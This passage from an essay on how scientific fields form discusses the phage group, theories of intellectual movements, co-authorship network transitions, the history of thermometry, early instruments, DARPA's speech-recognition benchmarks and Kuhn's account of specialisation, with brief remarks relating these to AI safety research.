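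He also found that few of the earliest members stayed in phage research for long. The group's continuity came more from the course, the shared viruses and the agreed standards of work than from its members. When Delbrück's interest in phages faded in the 1950s, the Caltech group carried on under Robert Edgar. In 1968, Edgar and Wood reported in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* that researchers had identified about 80 genes of the phage T4, roughly half of the total. Much of this progress came from a large collection of T4 mutants that Edgar and Richard Epstein had produced. They shared it freely with other laboratories, according to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*. The collection was far more useful to people who already worked on the same virus.

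A follower of Kuhn could instead credit the experiment on resistance, which came before both the treaty and the course and looks very much like one of Kuhn's exemplars. Gunther Stent, an early member of the group, wrote in 1963 that plaque counting, "probably more than any other single factor", was responsible for the extraordinary development of phage research (quoted in *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means*). Even the course may have mattered mainly because it spread techniques, which is how Maloy (2024) explains its influence in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*. But in the early 1940s Delbrück had hardly any students, and his colleagues were using viruses that nobody could compare. He solved both problems by organising people, and neither a good experiment nor a good technique would have solved them.

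Mullins did not think organisation was enough. He wrote that a group's success depends first on having a new theoretical approach to guide it, and that most groups never affect the course of science. Harvey objects that Mullins treated the content of the research as little more than something that held the group together, so his model cannot explain why one research programme succeeds and another fails. Harvey also thinks the four stages make the group's growth look more natural than it was. In his account, Delbrück, Szilard and other physicists decided in 1933 and 1934 to move into biology, then began recruiting the biologists they needed. People named "the phage group" and decided who had belonged to it only later. Mullins applied his stages to American sociology in a 1973 book. Harvey, who has studied the Chicago school of sociology in detail, considers the book's account of that school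 seriously inaccurate.

### Intellectual movements

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), treat the founding of a field as a kind of political campaign. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised effort to change how people in some area think or work, against resistance from those who hold the usual view. They call such movements inherently political because a successful one redistributes posts, money and attention.

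Muehlhauser (2014) quotes the theory's four propositions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview that MIRI published. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get resources such as funding and jobs, and if they have places to spend time with potential recruits. Its success also depends on whether they can present their ideas in terms that matter to the people they want to persuade.

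The phage group fits most of this quite well. The Rockefeller Foundation provided money and Cold Spring Harbor provided a meeting place. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger presented the gene as a problem worthy of physicists. James Watson, who later co-discovered the structure of DNA, said the "legendary figure" of Delbrück in this book drew him to the group. The first proposition is harder to apply, since Delbrück was a junior instructor in Nashville when he began to recruit, though he had eminent friends. Propositions this general are easy to match to a success after the event, but Frickel and Gross offered them as a starting point and illustrated them with failures as well as successes.

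Frickel told Muehlhauser that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, the ideas that win are those whose supporters build networks and alliances, and a good idea is "necessary but insufficient". His example was the US dispute over climate change. Climate scientists had good data and a theory that explained them, but their opponents organised first and blocked policies to reduce emissions. The scientists then produced better data and became better organised.

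This example makes it harder to treat organisation as a sign of maturity. Climate change deniers had funding, allies and a message that appealed to their audience, and they succeeded without being right. They won a political contest but did not create a science that anyone could build on. Founding a field takes more than winning such a contest, and Frickel's theory does not specify what else it requires.

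### When a network joins up

Luís Bettencourt, a physicist, and David Kaiser, a historian of science, used records of who had written papers with whom to look for a point at which scattered groups become one community. Their paper *Ideas That Bind* gives an example in which Alice writes a paper with Bashir, who later writes another with Carlos. Alice and Carlos have never worked together, but they are now linked through Bashir. A new field has many small clusters of authors linked in this way, with no links between clusters. As the field develops, the clusters merge until one, called the giant component, contains most of the authors.

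Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied nine fields: scrapie and prions, quantum computing, string theory, sustainability science, cosmic strings, cosmological inflation, H5N1 bird flu, nanotechnology and carbon nanotubes. The smallest had about 2,300 authors and the largest about 334,000. In each field the number of co-authorship links, E, grew with the number of authors, N, roughly according to the formula

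E = E₀N^α,

where E₀ and α are constants that differ from field to field. If α equals 1, links and authors increase in proportion, and the average author has as many co-authors in a large field as in a small one. If α is greater than 1, the network becomes denser as it grows. With an α of 1.22, for example, the average number of co-authors rises by about 16 per cent each time the field doubles in size.

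That average is called the average degree, ⟨k⟩. Each link joins two authors and so counts once for each of them, which gives

⟨k⟩ = 2E/N = 2E₀N^(α−1).

This formula makes sense only if E is the total number of links, though Bettencourt and Kaiser describe it as the number of links per author.

They found that the giant component forms when the average degree reaches a critical value. Quantum computing had 171 authors at that point, and its constants were E₀ = 0.38 and α = 1.22. The formula therefore predicts a critical average degree of

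2 × 0.38 × 171^0.22 ≈ 2.36.

The value they measured directly was 2.85. They say such gaps arise because the formula, which they fitted to a field's whole history, tends to give too few links while the network is small. That explanation fits quantum computing, but in five of the nine fields the formula gives too many. It predicts 7.44 for bird flu, against a measured 3.67, and 5.01 for scrapie, against a measured 2.03. The formula describes long-term growth very well but is poor at predicting when a particular field's network will join up.

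The critical value also varies, from 1.65 co-authors per person in cosmological inflation to 4.01 in carbon nanotubes. In a network with random links, a giant component appears once people average more than one link each. Research fields need a higher average because all the co-authors of a paper are linked to one another, and those links don't connect separate teams. The number of authors at the transition ranged from 18 for bird flu to 6,285 for sustainability science. Because the critical value varies between fields, nobody could tell from a young field's average number of co-authors whether it was about to cohere.

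Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that the transition nevertheless follows the same course in every field, and they model it on phase transitions in physics. Water and liquid helium boil at different temperatures, but near the critical point their properties change according to the same mathematical pattern. Similarly, the nine fields reached their transitions at different sizes, but a single set of exponents described all of them reasonably well. The data near the transition were noisy for most fields, and Bettencourt and Kaiser call the evidence suggestive. The exponents imply that when a field first joins up, it looks like a chain of tight groups of collaborators, with only a few people linking each group to the next. This agrees with Crane's finding that a small number of researchers connect the rest.

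### Ideas, postdocs and the case of cold fusion

All nine of these fields succeeded. The two researchers tested only one failed field, cold fusion, which was among the eight in an earlier study, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*. Cold fusion was the claim, first announced in 1989, that nuclear fusion could take place at room temperature in simple laboratory apparatus. A report on the same research, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, counted 871 publications on the subject by 1,637 authors. That was more than enough for a giant component to form, but none did. The exponent α was 0.99, with a margin of error of 0.02, so the network was not getting denser. In the other seven fields α was above 1, though only slightly for bird flu, at 1.05.

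The researchers think that people can collaborate widely only when they share concepts and techniques, and that cold fusion researchers never had any that worked. The history of quantum computing supports this. Before about 1995 the field had no unified framework, and its network grew slowly without becoming denser. That changed with new quantum algorithms. Kuhn would have expected this order, in which the achievement comes before the connected community. On this reading, the giant component results from a field's maturity, and a funder would not create a field by paying researchers to write papers together.

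But Bettencourt and Kaiser also suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, a cause that has little to do with ideas. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many young scientists have spent several years after their doctorate moving between institutions and writing papers with new colleagues at each one. This would link distant groups in almost any field. It might also explain why α was higher in theoretical physics than in biomedicine, where postdoctoral posts last about a third longer, so people move less often. If the hypothesis is right, their measurements partly reflect the academic labour market, which would not have surprised Ben-David and Collins.

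A larger test gave mixed results. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, then drew a co-authorship network for each topic. Many networks developed as Bettencourt and Kaiser would predict, with separate groups joining into a loose, branching structure that then filled in with cross-links. But the network for transport measurements never got beyond the branching stage, and the one for the mechanical properties of materials never formed a giant component. Both subjects are respectable, and the lack of a giant component does not show that the research is unsound. But the two subjects may not be fields in the social sense, since the software grouped papers by vocabulary, and people who use the same words do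 not necessarily regard one another as colleagues.

A connected co-authorship network also doesn't show that the research is right. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the transition to one at most a necessary condition for a breakthrough, because very large networks, such as all the inventors with United States patents, can go through it without being a single field. String theory is a clearer example. Its α of 1.36 is among the highest they found, and its researchers have long formed one connected community, yet physicists have still not confirmed the theory by experiment. A map of joint papers in AI safety and AI ethics could show which researchers collaborate, but a reader would need other evidence to judge whether their conclusions are correct.

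### The groups that failed

Most studies of how fields form start with an existing field and work backwards. They will find a gifted organiser, a summer school or a timely grant, but they cannot show how many other groups had the same advantages and disappeared. Mullins believed that most groups fail, yet he built his model from one that succeeded.

The few studies of failed fields suggest that early growth is a poor predictor of whether a field will last. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, examined cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist. Publications on polywater rose from 20 in 1968 to 132 in 1970, then fell to 5 in 1974. Publications on cold fusion peaked at 320 in 1990 and fell to 20 in 2001. Both subjects quickly attracted researchers from several disciplines, but so did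 some discoveries that lasted. Ackermann cites an earlier study which found that the literature on pulsars grew in its first two years much as polywater's did. The rapid growth of AI safety is therefore compatible with either success or failure.

Frickel acknowledged to Muehlhauser that case studies reveal little about the general conditions under which movements succeed. He wanted to compare movements across disciplines, countries and decades, but had not yet worked out how to identify them all systematically, including those that left little trace.

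Delbrück's later career provides a small comparison of this kind. In the early 1950s he became interested in how organisms sense and respond to their surroundings, and he chose to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. He formed a group around it, as he had done with phages. From 1965 he organised eight summer workshops, each about two months long, and led or took part in all of them. More than 100 people came. The organiser, the place and the method of recruitment were much the same as before, and by then Delbrück was famous and a professor at Caltech. But *Phycomyces* never became nearly as important to biology as phages had been. It is far more complicated than a virus, and its responses to light were not suited to the kind of simple, countable experiment that had attracted people to phages.

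## The view that instruments and agreed measurements come first

Phage research grew quickly partly because anyone could count the plaques. Some historians and philosophers of science would say this kind of measurement is central to how a field becomes a science. In their view, researchers can agree on how to measure something while still disagreeing about what it is. The measurements help them choose between theories, and better theories help them build better instruments. The thermometer is the best-studied case, largely because of Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

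### Fixing the ends of the scale

To find out whether a thermometer is accurate, its maker has to compare the reading with the true temperature. But the maker needs an accurate thermometer to find the true temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, gives his general version of the problem. Researchers want to measure a quantity X that they cannot observe directly, such as temperature. They infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury, using a law of the form

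X = f(Y).

To test this law they would need to know both X and Y, and they do not yet have any values of X.

Early thermometer makers made little effort to agree on a standard. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own. They needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Candidates listed in the NYU slides include the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear if kept still.

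Thermometer makers could narrow down which events might always happen at the same temperature before they had a thermometer. People can feel that boiling water is hotter than snow, and this was enough for them to develop the thermoscope, a device in which a fluid expands when heated but that gives no numerical temperature. If the fluid stops at the same height every time someone puts the device in melting ice, ice probably always melts at the same temperature.

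People had reason to trust thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with their sense of touch, and they could then use thermoscopes to correct that sense. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, will feel the lukewarm water as cool with the first hand and warm with the second. A thermoscope shows that the water is the same temperature throughout. Chang argues that a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough for people to trust it, but that they can then use it to correct the old one in particular cases.

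Boiling water was a popular fixed point for thermometers, but it did not always boil at the same temperature. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, describes a thermometer from the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to King George III, with two boiling points. Water "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "boyles vehemently" at 212°F. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee under Henry Cavendish to recommend fixed points. One member, Jean-André De Luc, had spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. When he heated this water, it reached 112.2°C before it exploded into steam. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Chang suspected that such reports were mistaken, but when he repeated some of the experiments, his airless water reached 108 or 109°C.

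These investigators had all used thermometers whose makers assumed that water boils at 100°C. Chang's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?*, from the University of Cambridge, explains why this worked. Water reached the most extreme temperatures only before it boiled, and cooled once boiling began. De Luc never recorded more than 103°C in water that was boiling. The air in ordinary water and the slight roughness or dirt of ordinary pots also keep the temperature closer to 100°C. The committee's main contribution was advising makers to reduce the remaining variation by hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the reading hardly changed with the depth of the water or the speed of boiling.

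Cavendish and De Luc disagreed about why the steam method worked. Cavendish believed that steam leaves the water at a fixed temperature even if the water is hotter. De Luc could not see how steam could bubble through hotter water without becoming as hot as the water. According to the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, he still proposed that they carry on testing "without dwelling on causes", and he accepted the steam method because its readings were steady. The committee also approved two methods that used water, one of them De Luc's.

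In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C even when it came from water hotter than 105°C. But around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken found that steam can cool below this fixed point without condensing if the air contains no dust. The steam method had apparently worked so well partly because ordinary air is dusty. Thermometer makers had used it for a century without fully understanding why it was reliable.

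### Comparing thermometers with one another

Two fixed points on a temperature scale don't determine the readings between them. Suppose a maker fills one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks 0 and 100 on each at the same fixed points, and divides the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

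De Luc tested which liquid was right by mixing freezing and boiling water in known proportions. On the scale he used, ice melted at 0 degrees and water boiled at 80, so equal amounts should give a temperature of 40 degrees. In that mixture mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton and the mineralogist René-Just Haüy rejected this assumption. They used different versions of the theory that heat is a material substance, and Dalton concluded that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while Haüy concluded that they were cooler. They could not settle the matter without a thermometer they all trusted.

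In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another in the same conditions, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.

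An air thermometer measures temperature by the pressure of the air sealed inside it. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, so that at 0 degrees the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. He compared them up to almost 340 degrees, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 of a degree. He had to assume only that an object cannot have two temperatures at once, and did not need to decide what heat was.

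He did not entirely avoid circularity, since he used mercury thermometers to measure the air temperature in the thin tubes of his apparatus. Chang considers this legitimate because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly have affected the result.

Regnault's test could not show that a thermometer was correct, because thermometers of one type can agree with one another and all be wrong. He never showed that air expands evenly as it warms, and two types of thermometer could each have passed his test and still contradicted each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that he could always have varied more conditions, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* adds that two methods may agree only because they respond to different properties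 that usually change together. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the instruments work in different ways and have been compared over a wide range.

Researchers sometimes had little reason to trust their measurements except that different methods gave similar results. Mercury thermometers are useless in a pottery kiln, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang argues, in a passage quoted by NYU, that these other methods were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main advantage was that they agreed with one another.

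### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Researchers start from knowledge they know to be imperfect, use it to learn more, and then use what they learned to improve the starting point. He illustrates it with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit met when trying to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids. The vessel warms or cools the mixture unless it starts at the mixture's temperature, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids. The experimenter measures the mixture, brings the vessel to the measured temperature and repeats the experiment.

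A little arithmetic shows why this works. Let r be the vessel's share of the total heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm the vessel and its contents by one degree. If the vessel starts e degrees away from the right temperature, the first measurement will be wrong by re degrees. The second will be wrong by r²e, and the nth by

rⁿe.

An experimenter can reach a good answer from a poor first guess if each round of correction shrinks the error. If r, the fraction of the error left after each round, is 0.1 and the first guess is 10 degrees out, the errors after the next three rounds are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 degrees.

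In this example the errors are certain to shrink, because r is less than 1. Researchers in a new field have no such guarantee, and they cannot check their progress against the truth because they do not know it. Chang thinks they should judge each stage by whether it improves qualities such as accuracy, consistency and scope. He calls one kind of improvement "enrichment", in which researchers keep the earlier knowledge and add to it, as they did when they put numbers on a thermoscope. He calls the other "self-correction", in which they use the earlier knowledge to find faults in it. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses while looking through them.

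Theory became more useful as the measurements improved. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the new theory of heat engines to define temperature without referring to mercury, air or any other substance. According to the NYU slides, Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier later put his definition into practice through repeated correction. Physicists had used gas thermometers to develop the theory of heat, and they now used the theory to work out how inaccurate those thermometers were.

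The measurements also outlasted some of the theories. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept of temperature kept its meaning through two radical changes in the theory around it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a field needs a shared theory before its members can build on one another's work. Kuhn could reply that Cavendish and De Luc already shared a good deal, including Joseph Black's discovery that water absorbs a lot of heat when it turns to steam. He could add that the steam method was itself an exemplar.

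Temperature may also be an unusually easy case. It is a single quantity that affects many other things in fairly simple ways, which is why such different instruments could give matching readings. If a field's central concept covers several loosely related properties, its researchers may refine their instruments for decades without getting the readings to agree.

### Detectors that only one person could read

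Some early instruments were much cruder than a thermoscope. The organisation Leverage Research studies what it calls "early stage science", looking for patterns in how new fields make their first discoveries. Its cases include Alessandro Volta's work on electricity and Galileo's on the telescope.

In 1780 the Italian physician Luigi Galvani announced that he had discovered "animal electricity". A dissected frog's leg twitched when he hung it on an iron hook and touched it with another metal, and he concluded that the leg was producing the electricity. Volta suspected that it came from the two metals. To test this he needed to detect a current too weak to produce the usual signs, a spark or a shock. He knew that electricity produces a bitter taste, so he touched different pairs of metals to either side of his tongue and found that some pairs produced the taste and others did not.

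This was good evidence that the metals mattered, but a supporter of Galvani could have answered that a tongue is part of an animal too. Volta's next invention, the pile, was harder to explain away. He stacked zinc and copper alternately, with brine-soaked cloth or cardboard between them, and got a strong, steady current with no animal involved. The pile was the forerunner of the battery. Experimenters could not get a steady current from the Leyden jar, which discharged all at once.

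Leverage Research describes Galvani and Volta as working without an accepted paradigm for electricity. Kuhn would have disputed this, since he thought electricians had acquired one by 1780 and named Volta among those whose writings showed it. If Kuhn was right, Volta was improvising at the edge of a settled field when he used his tongue as a detector. His work would still show how much a researcher can learn from a detector that gives no numbers.

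Galileo's telescope was a better instrument than Volta's tongue, but he found it harder to convince people. In 1610 he took the telescope to Bologna to show a group of scholars the moons of Jupiter. His notes record two moons on the first night and all four on the second. None of the scholars saw any. They agreed that the telescope worked well on earthly objects, where they could check what it showed, but decided it was unreliable in the heavens.

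This was a reasonable conclusion. Nobody understood the optics well, the telescope had no proper mount, and its field of view was so small that Jupiter was hard to find and keep in view. The historian Albert Van Helden, whom Leverage Research quotes, has taken students to look for the moons through a replica. All of them were sure the moons were there, but some saw every visible moon, others one or two, and others none.

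When each astronomer had a different handmade telescope, they could not settle disputes by looking again. In 1643 Antonius Rheita announced new moons around Jupiter and Saturn. When other astronomers failed to find them, he said that only his new telescope was powerful enough. The argument lasted until 1647, when Johannes Hevelius, who claimed to have an even more powerful telescope, convinced astronomers that Rheita's moons were background stars. Astronomers had no equivalent of Regnault's test, because they could not tell a bad observation from a bad instrument. Over time they made better lenses, learned more optics and found better ways to report what they saw.

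Leverage Research suggests that young fields often develop in this way, with better theories leading to better instruments and better instruments leading to better theories. Like most researchers who study new fields, Leverage started with successes, but it did so deliberately, because it wanted to describe effective early research. A study of failures would include N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. He detected the rays by faint changes in the brightness of a spark or a screen, and several colleagues learned to see the changes too, but the rays did not exist. In both Blondlot's case and Galileo's, trained observers saw an effect that others did not, and someone who knew only that would have had trouble telling the two cases apart at the time.

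### A language before a toolbox

Galvani and Volta also needed words for what they were trying to detect. In 2009, Alex Shneider, founder of the vaccine company Cure Lab, published a theory of how disciplines develop in which language comes first. A physicist's blog post, *Four Stages of Science* (2009), summarises the theory.

In Shneider's first stage, researchers introduce a new subject and a new language for describing it. They are often imprecise because many of the facts are missing. According to Urban, in *Evolution of science*, Shneider thought that these researchers sometimes even have to be inaccurate, and he counted James Watson and Francis Crick, who described the structure of DNA, among them. Second-stage researchers develop the discipline's techniques, often by adapting methods from other fields. They need to be inventive and willing to take risks. In the third stage, researchers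 apply these techniques and produce most of the discipline's data and useful knowledge, which calls for careful, hard-working people. Fourth-stage researchers organise this knowledge, pass it on and find applications for it.

The theory is a useful reminder that a young field may need people whose work would look careless in an older one. But its first two stages, in which a field develops a language and then a toolbox, do not fit thermometry very well, because the thermometer helped to create the language. In 1753 the *Pennsylvania Gazette* still reported that "the liquor in the thermometer rose thirty degrees". People generally began to describe the temperature itself in degrees only later in the century, after they had become used to the instrument.

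*Four Stages of Science* also objects that few scientists or disciplines belong purely to one stage, so it would be better to classify individual projects. It adds that most of Shneider's examples come from biology and chemistry in past centuries. It also argues that a discipline can get stuck at any stage because money and researchers attract each other, which makes a discipline's size a poor guide to its promise.

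### Speech recognition and the common task

By the late 1960s, engineers working on computer speech recognition had plenty of tools but no agreed way to tell which ones worked. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, attacked the whole field in a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce argued that native speakers of English can follow a conversation on a noisy train that fluent foreigners cannot, because they guess most of what they seem to hear. He inferred that a machine could not recognise general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He called the research a deception and a waste of money, and complained that it had produced no simple, clear and certain knowledge. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several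 years.

In the 1980s the US defence research agency, DARPA, organised a new programme around a common task, a problem that competing teams attack with the same data and the same scoring rule. The teams received the same recordings and transcripts to develop their systems on, and were then tested on recordings they had not seen. The main score was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words the speaker said, S is the number that the system replaced with wrong ones, D is the number it left out and I is the number it added. If someone says "show me flights to Boston" and the system writes "show flights to Austin now", it has left out one word, replaced one and added one. That is three errors in five words, or 60 per cent.

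The teams could use this score without agreeing on a theory of speech. In 1989 researchers in the programme still said they lacked a complete model of the speech signal. But a team could now show that its method worked better than another's, and other teams could copy that method and measure whether it helped them too. Funders could also see what they were paying for, which mattered because Pierce had accused the field of deceiving them.

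The most successful systems were statistical. Given a sound X, they looked for the sequence of words W that gave the highest value of

P(X|W) × P(W).

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words, which engineers estimated by counting how often words follow one another in large collections of text. Pierce was right that listeners depend on knowing what people are likely to say, but a machine could get some of that knowledge from these counts without understanding the words.

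A chart presented at ICASSP (2005), a signal-processing conference, shows progress on the DARPA tests from 1988 to 2003. The early tests used speech read aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. As systems improved, the organisers moved on to vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, and to spontaneous requests, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. When engineers replaced large parts of the older statistical systems with neural networks in the 2010s, they could show the improvement on some of the same telephone recordings. The common task remained useful after the methods changed, much as the steam point had after theories of heat changed.

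A whole field can also pursue the wrong problem because it has agreed on a score. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, made this kind of objection while error rates were still falling. Two papers at the same meeting had argued that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people and that small improvements would close the gap. Levinson replied that machines were much further from human performance than that, and that researchers needed a revolution in their thinking. Small improvements took the field further than he expected, but the later change to neural networks was a larger step.

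A falling error rate can also give a misleading picture of how well systems work outside the test. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, praised ten years of remarkable progress but warned that even slight noise could make systems much worse. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* describes a recent trial of a voice-controlled robotic arm support in which about 23 per cent of spoken commands failed at the first attempt, although published word error rates for the same speech recogniser are typically 3 to 8 per cent. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the users were not native speakers of English and had to say words like "glenohumeral". Even so, a buyer who had seen only the published rates would have had a poor idea of how often commands would fail.

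A deeper problem is that the score may not measure what people want from the system. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure, and this is also a concern with tests of AI systems. *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* reports an average word error rate of 25 per cent for recordings of therapy sessions. On a separate measure of difference in meaning, however, the machine's sentences scored 1.20 against human transcripts, close to the 1.14 for paraphrases chosen by people and far below the 2.97 for pairs of random sentences. Conversely, a single wrong word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a system leaves "not" out of "I am not going to hurt myself", it has made one error in seven words, the same as if it had left out "going". A team competing only on word error rate therefore has no incentive to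 prioritise avoiding the more serious error.

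## The view that fields mature by dividing, without one shared theory

DARPA could judge the speech recognition teams by a single score because they were all working on the same problem. In most large fields, people work on different problems, and many would have little use for each other's methods or theory. Some philosophers and historians think this is how mature science normally works. In their view, researchers divide into specialties whose members agree on a great deal, and the specialties then find ways to exchange results without adopting a shared theory.

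### New specialties as new species

In 1962 Kuhn treated biochemistry, which grew out of specialties that were already mature, as an exception to his account. He later came to think that such division is central to scientific progress. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) observed that a scientific revolution usually leaves more specialties than there were before. Some split off from a parent, as many sciences once did from philosophy and medicine. Others, such as physical chemistry and molecular biology, begin where two existing specialties seem to overlap. People often welcome these as a reunification of science, but the new fields rarely merge with either parent. They acquire their own journals and society, and often their own departments. Kuhn, who had once compared revolutions to mutations, now compared them to speciation, in which one population stops interbreeding with its relatives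 and becomes a new species.

Kuhn thought differences in vocabulary keep specialties apart. Each community has what he called a lexicon, a system of words for sorting things into kinds. Two kinds in the same lexicon cannot share members unless one is a subdivision of the other. No dog is also a cat, for example, and people who met an animal that was both would have to redraw their categories. For the same reason, a community cannot simply add a neighbour's words to its own if the neighbour sorts the same things differently. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy counted the sun, but not the earth, as a planet, so they had no way to express what Copernicus meant by "planets travel around the sun".

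Specialties that exist side by side can differ in the same way. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn described an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single atom of helium was a molecule. The chemist said it was, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, but the physicist said it was not, because it does not produce a molecule's spectrum. Someone can learn both usages, but Kuhn warned that they must always remember which community they are talking to.

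Kuhn accepted this conclusion reluctantly and thought limited communication was "the necessary price of increasingly powerful cognitive tools". A group with its own precise vocabulary can agree on what counts as evidence and develop methods for a narrow range of problems. He suspected that a science with a single vocabulary would solve fewer puzzles overall, and that a determined effort to unify knowledge might slow its growth.

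The comparison with species is imperfect because separated species seldom exchange genes, whereas specialists borrow one another's methods all the time. In the address, which he presented as a sketch for a book, Kuhn also offered little evidence that the barriers themselves cause progress.

### Hormones, viruses and genes

The philosopher K. Brad Wray developed the sketch further in a 2011 book. According to *Kuhn's Evolutionary Social Epistemology*, a review with the same title as the book, Wray considers the barriers between neighbouring specialties essential, because isolated groups can develop the instruments and concepts that make their results more accurate. He also thinks it is a mistake to explain new specialties mainly by careers, as Ben-David and Collins explained experimental psychology. As Politi summarises the objection in *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery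 of the Structure of DNA*, a crowded job market may explain why people want to leave a field, but not how a new field comes to exist for them to join. Wray instead explains new specialties by discoveries that the existing classifications cannot accommodate.

One of his examples is endocrinology, the study of hormones. At the start of the twentieth century, physiologists mainly credited nerves with coordinating digestion. In 1902 William Bayliss and Ernest Starling cut the nerves to a loop of a dog's intestine and put acid into the loop, and the pancreas still released its juice. They then ground up some of the intestine's lining with acid and injected the extract into a vein. The pancreas responded again, so a chemical in the blood must have carried the signal. Starling later called such chemicals hormones, and endocrinology developed from research on them.

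Wray's other example is virology. In the 1890s Dmitri Ivanovsky and Martinus Beijerinck passed the sap of diseased tobacco plants through porcelain filters fine enough to hold back bacteria. The filtered sap still infected healthy plants. A poison might also have passed through, but it would have weakened with dilution, and this agent multiplied in each new plant. Researchers argued for decades about whether such agents were very small bacteria, chemicals or something else. Those who regarded them as a separate kind of agent eventually formed their own specialty, and the journal *Virology* first appeared in 1955.

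Both examples support Wray's claim that an unclassifiable discovery can start a specialty, but they are weaker evidence for the language barrier. Politi points out that bacteriologists largely stopped using the word "virus" in their own work once virology had separated, so the two groups have few conflicting meanings to confuse. Bacteriologists can understand virologists, and the two specialties may simply study different things. McDowell (2025) also argues that the divergence of vocabularies when a discipline divides is a different phenomenon from the divergence between an old theory and its successor. Virologists may have become more precise just because they spent all their time on viruses. Some historians also trace virology's development through its experimental techniques instead of its concepts, and the porcelain filter fits that account well.

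Politi thinks the important disagreements happen earlier, while a specialty is forming, when researchers may understand one another and still disagree about whether the new approach is worth pursuing. His main case is molecular biology, which the phage group helped to create. In 1936 the geneticist Hermann Muller wrote that geneticists were "helpless" to analyse the properties of genes any further, and he appealed to physicists and chemists. One group of researchers, mostly in Britain, worked on the structure of genes, while another, mostly in the United States, wanted to know how hereditary information is passed on. The discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953 was a first step towards answering the structural question, but researchers needed new methods and ideas from information theory to make progress on how the information is passed on.

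People who moved into molecular biology had to learn new concepts and give up some of their old methods. Politi concludes that founding a specialty is a small revolution for those who take part, even if most of their former colleagues carry on as before. If he is right, a survey of a whole field could show little change while a few dozen of its members completely reorganised their work.

A simpler explanation of specialisation is that there is too much to know. Casadevall and Fang (2015), in *Field Science*, suggest that fields arise naturally as information accumulates and research communities grow. This would explain why specialisation is so common, but not why some subjects never become coherent, since information accumulates in those too.

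### Toulmin's three kinds of discipline

The specialties that Kuhn, Wray and Politi discuss grew out of established sciences. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *Human Understanding* (1972), proposed a classification that also covers fields with less orderly origins. He thought that shared aims hold a discipline together while its theories change. In his account, the aims also generate the discipline's problems:

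problems = explanatory ideals − current capacities.

For example, if chemists aim to explain every reaction by the structure of the molecules involved, each reaction they cannot yet explain this way is a problem for them.

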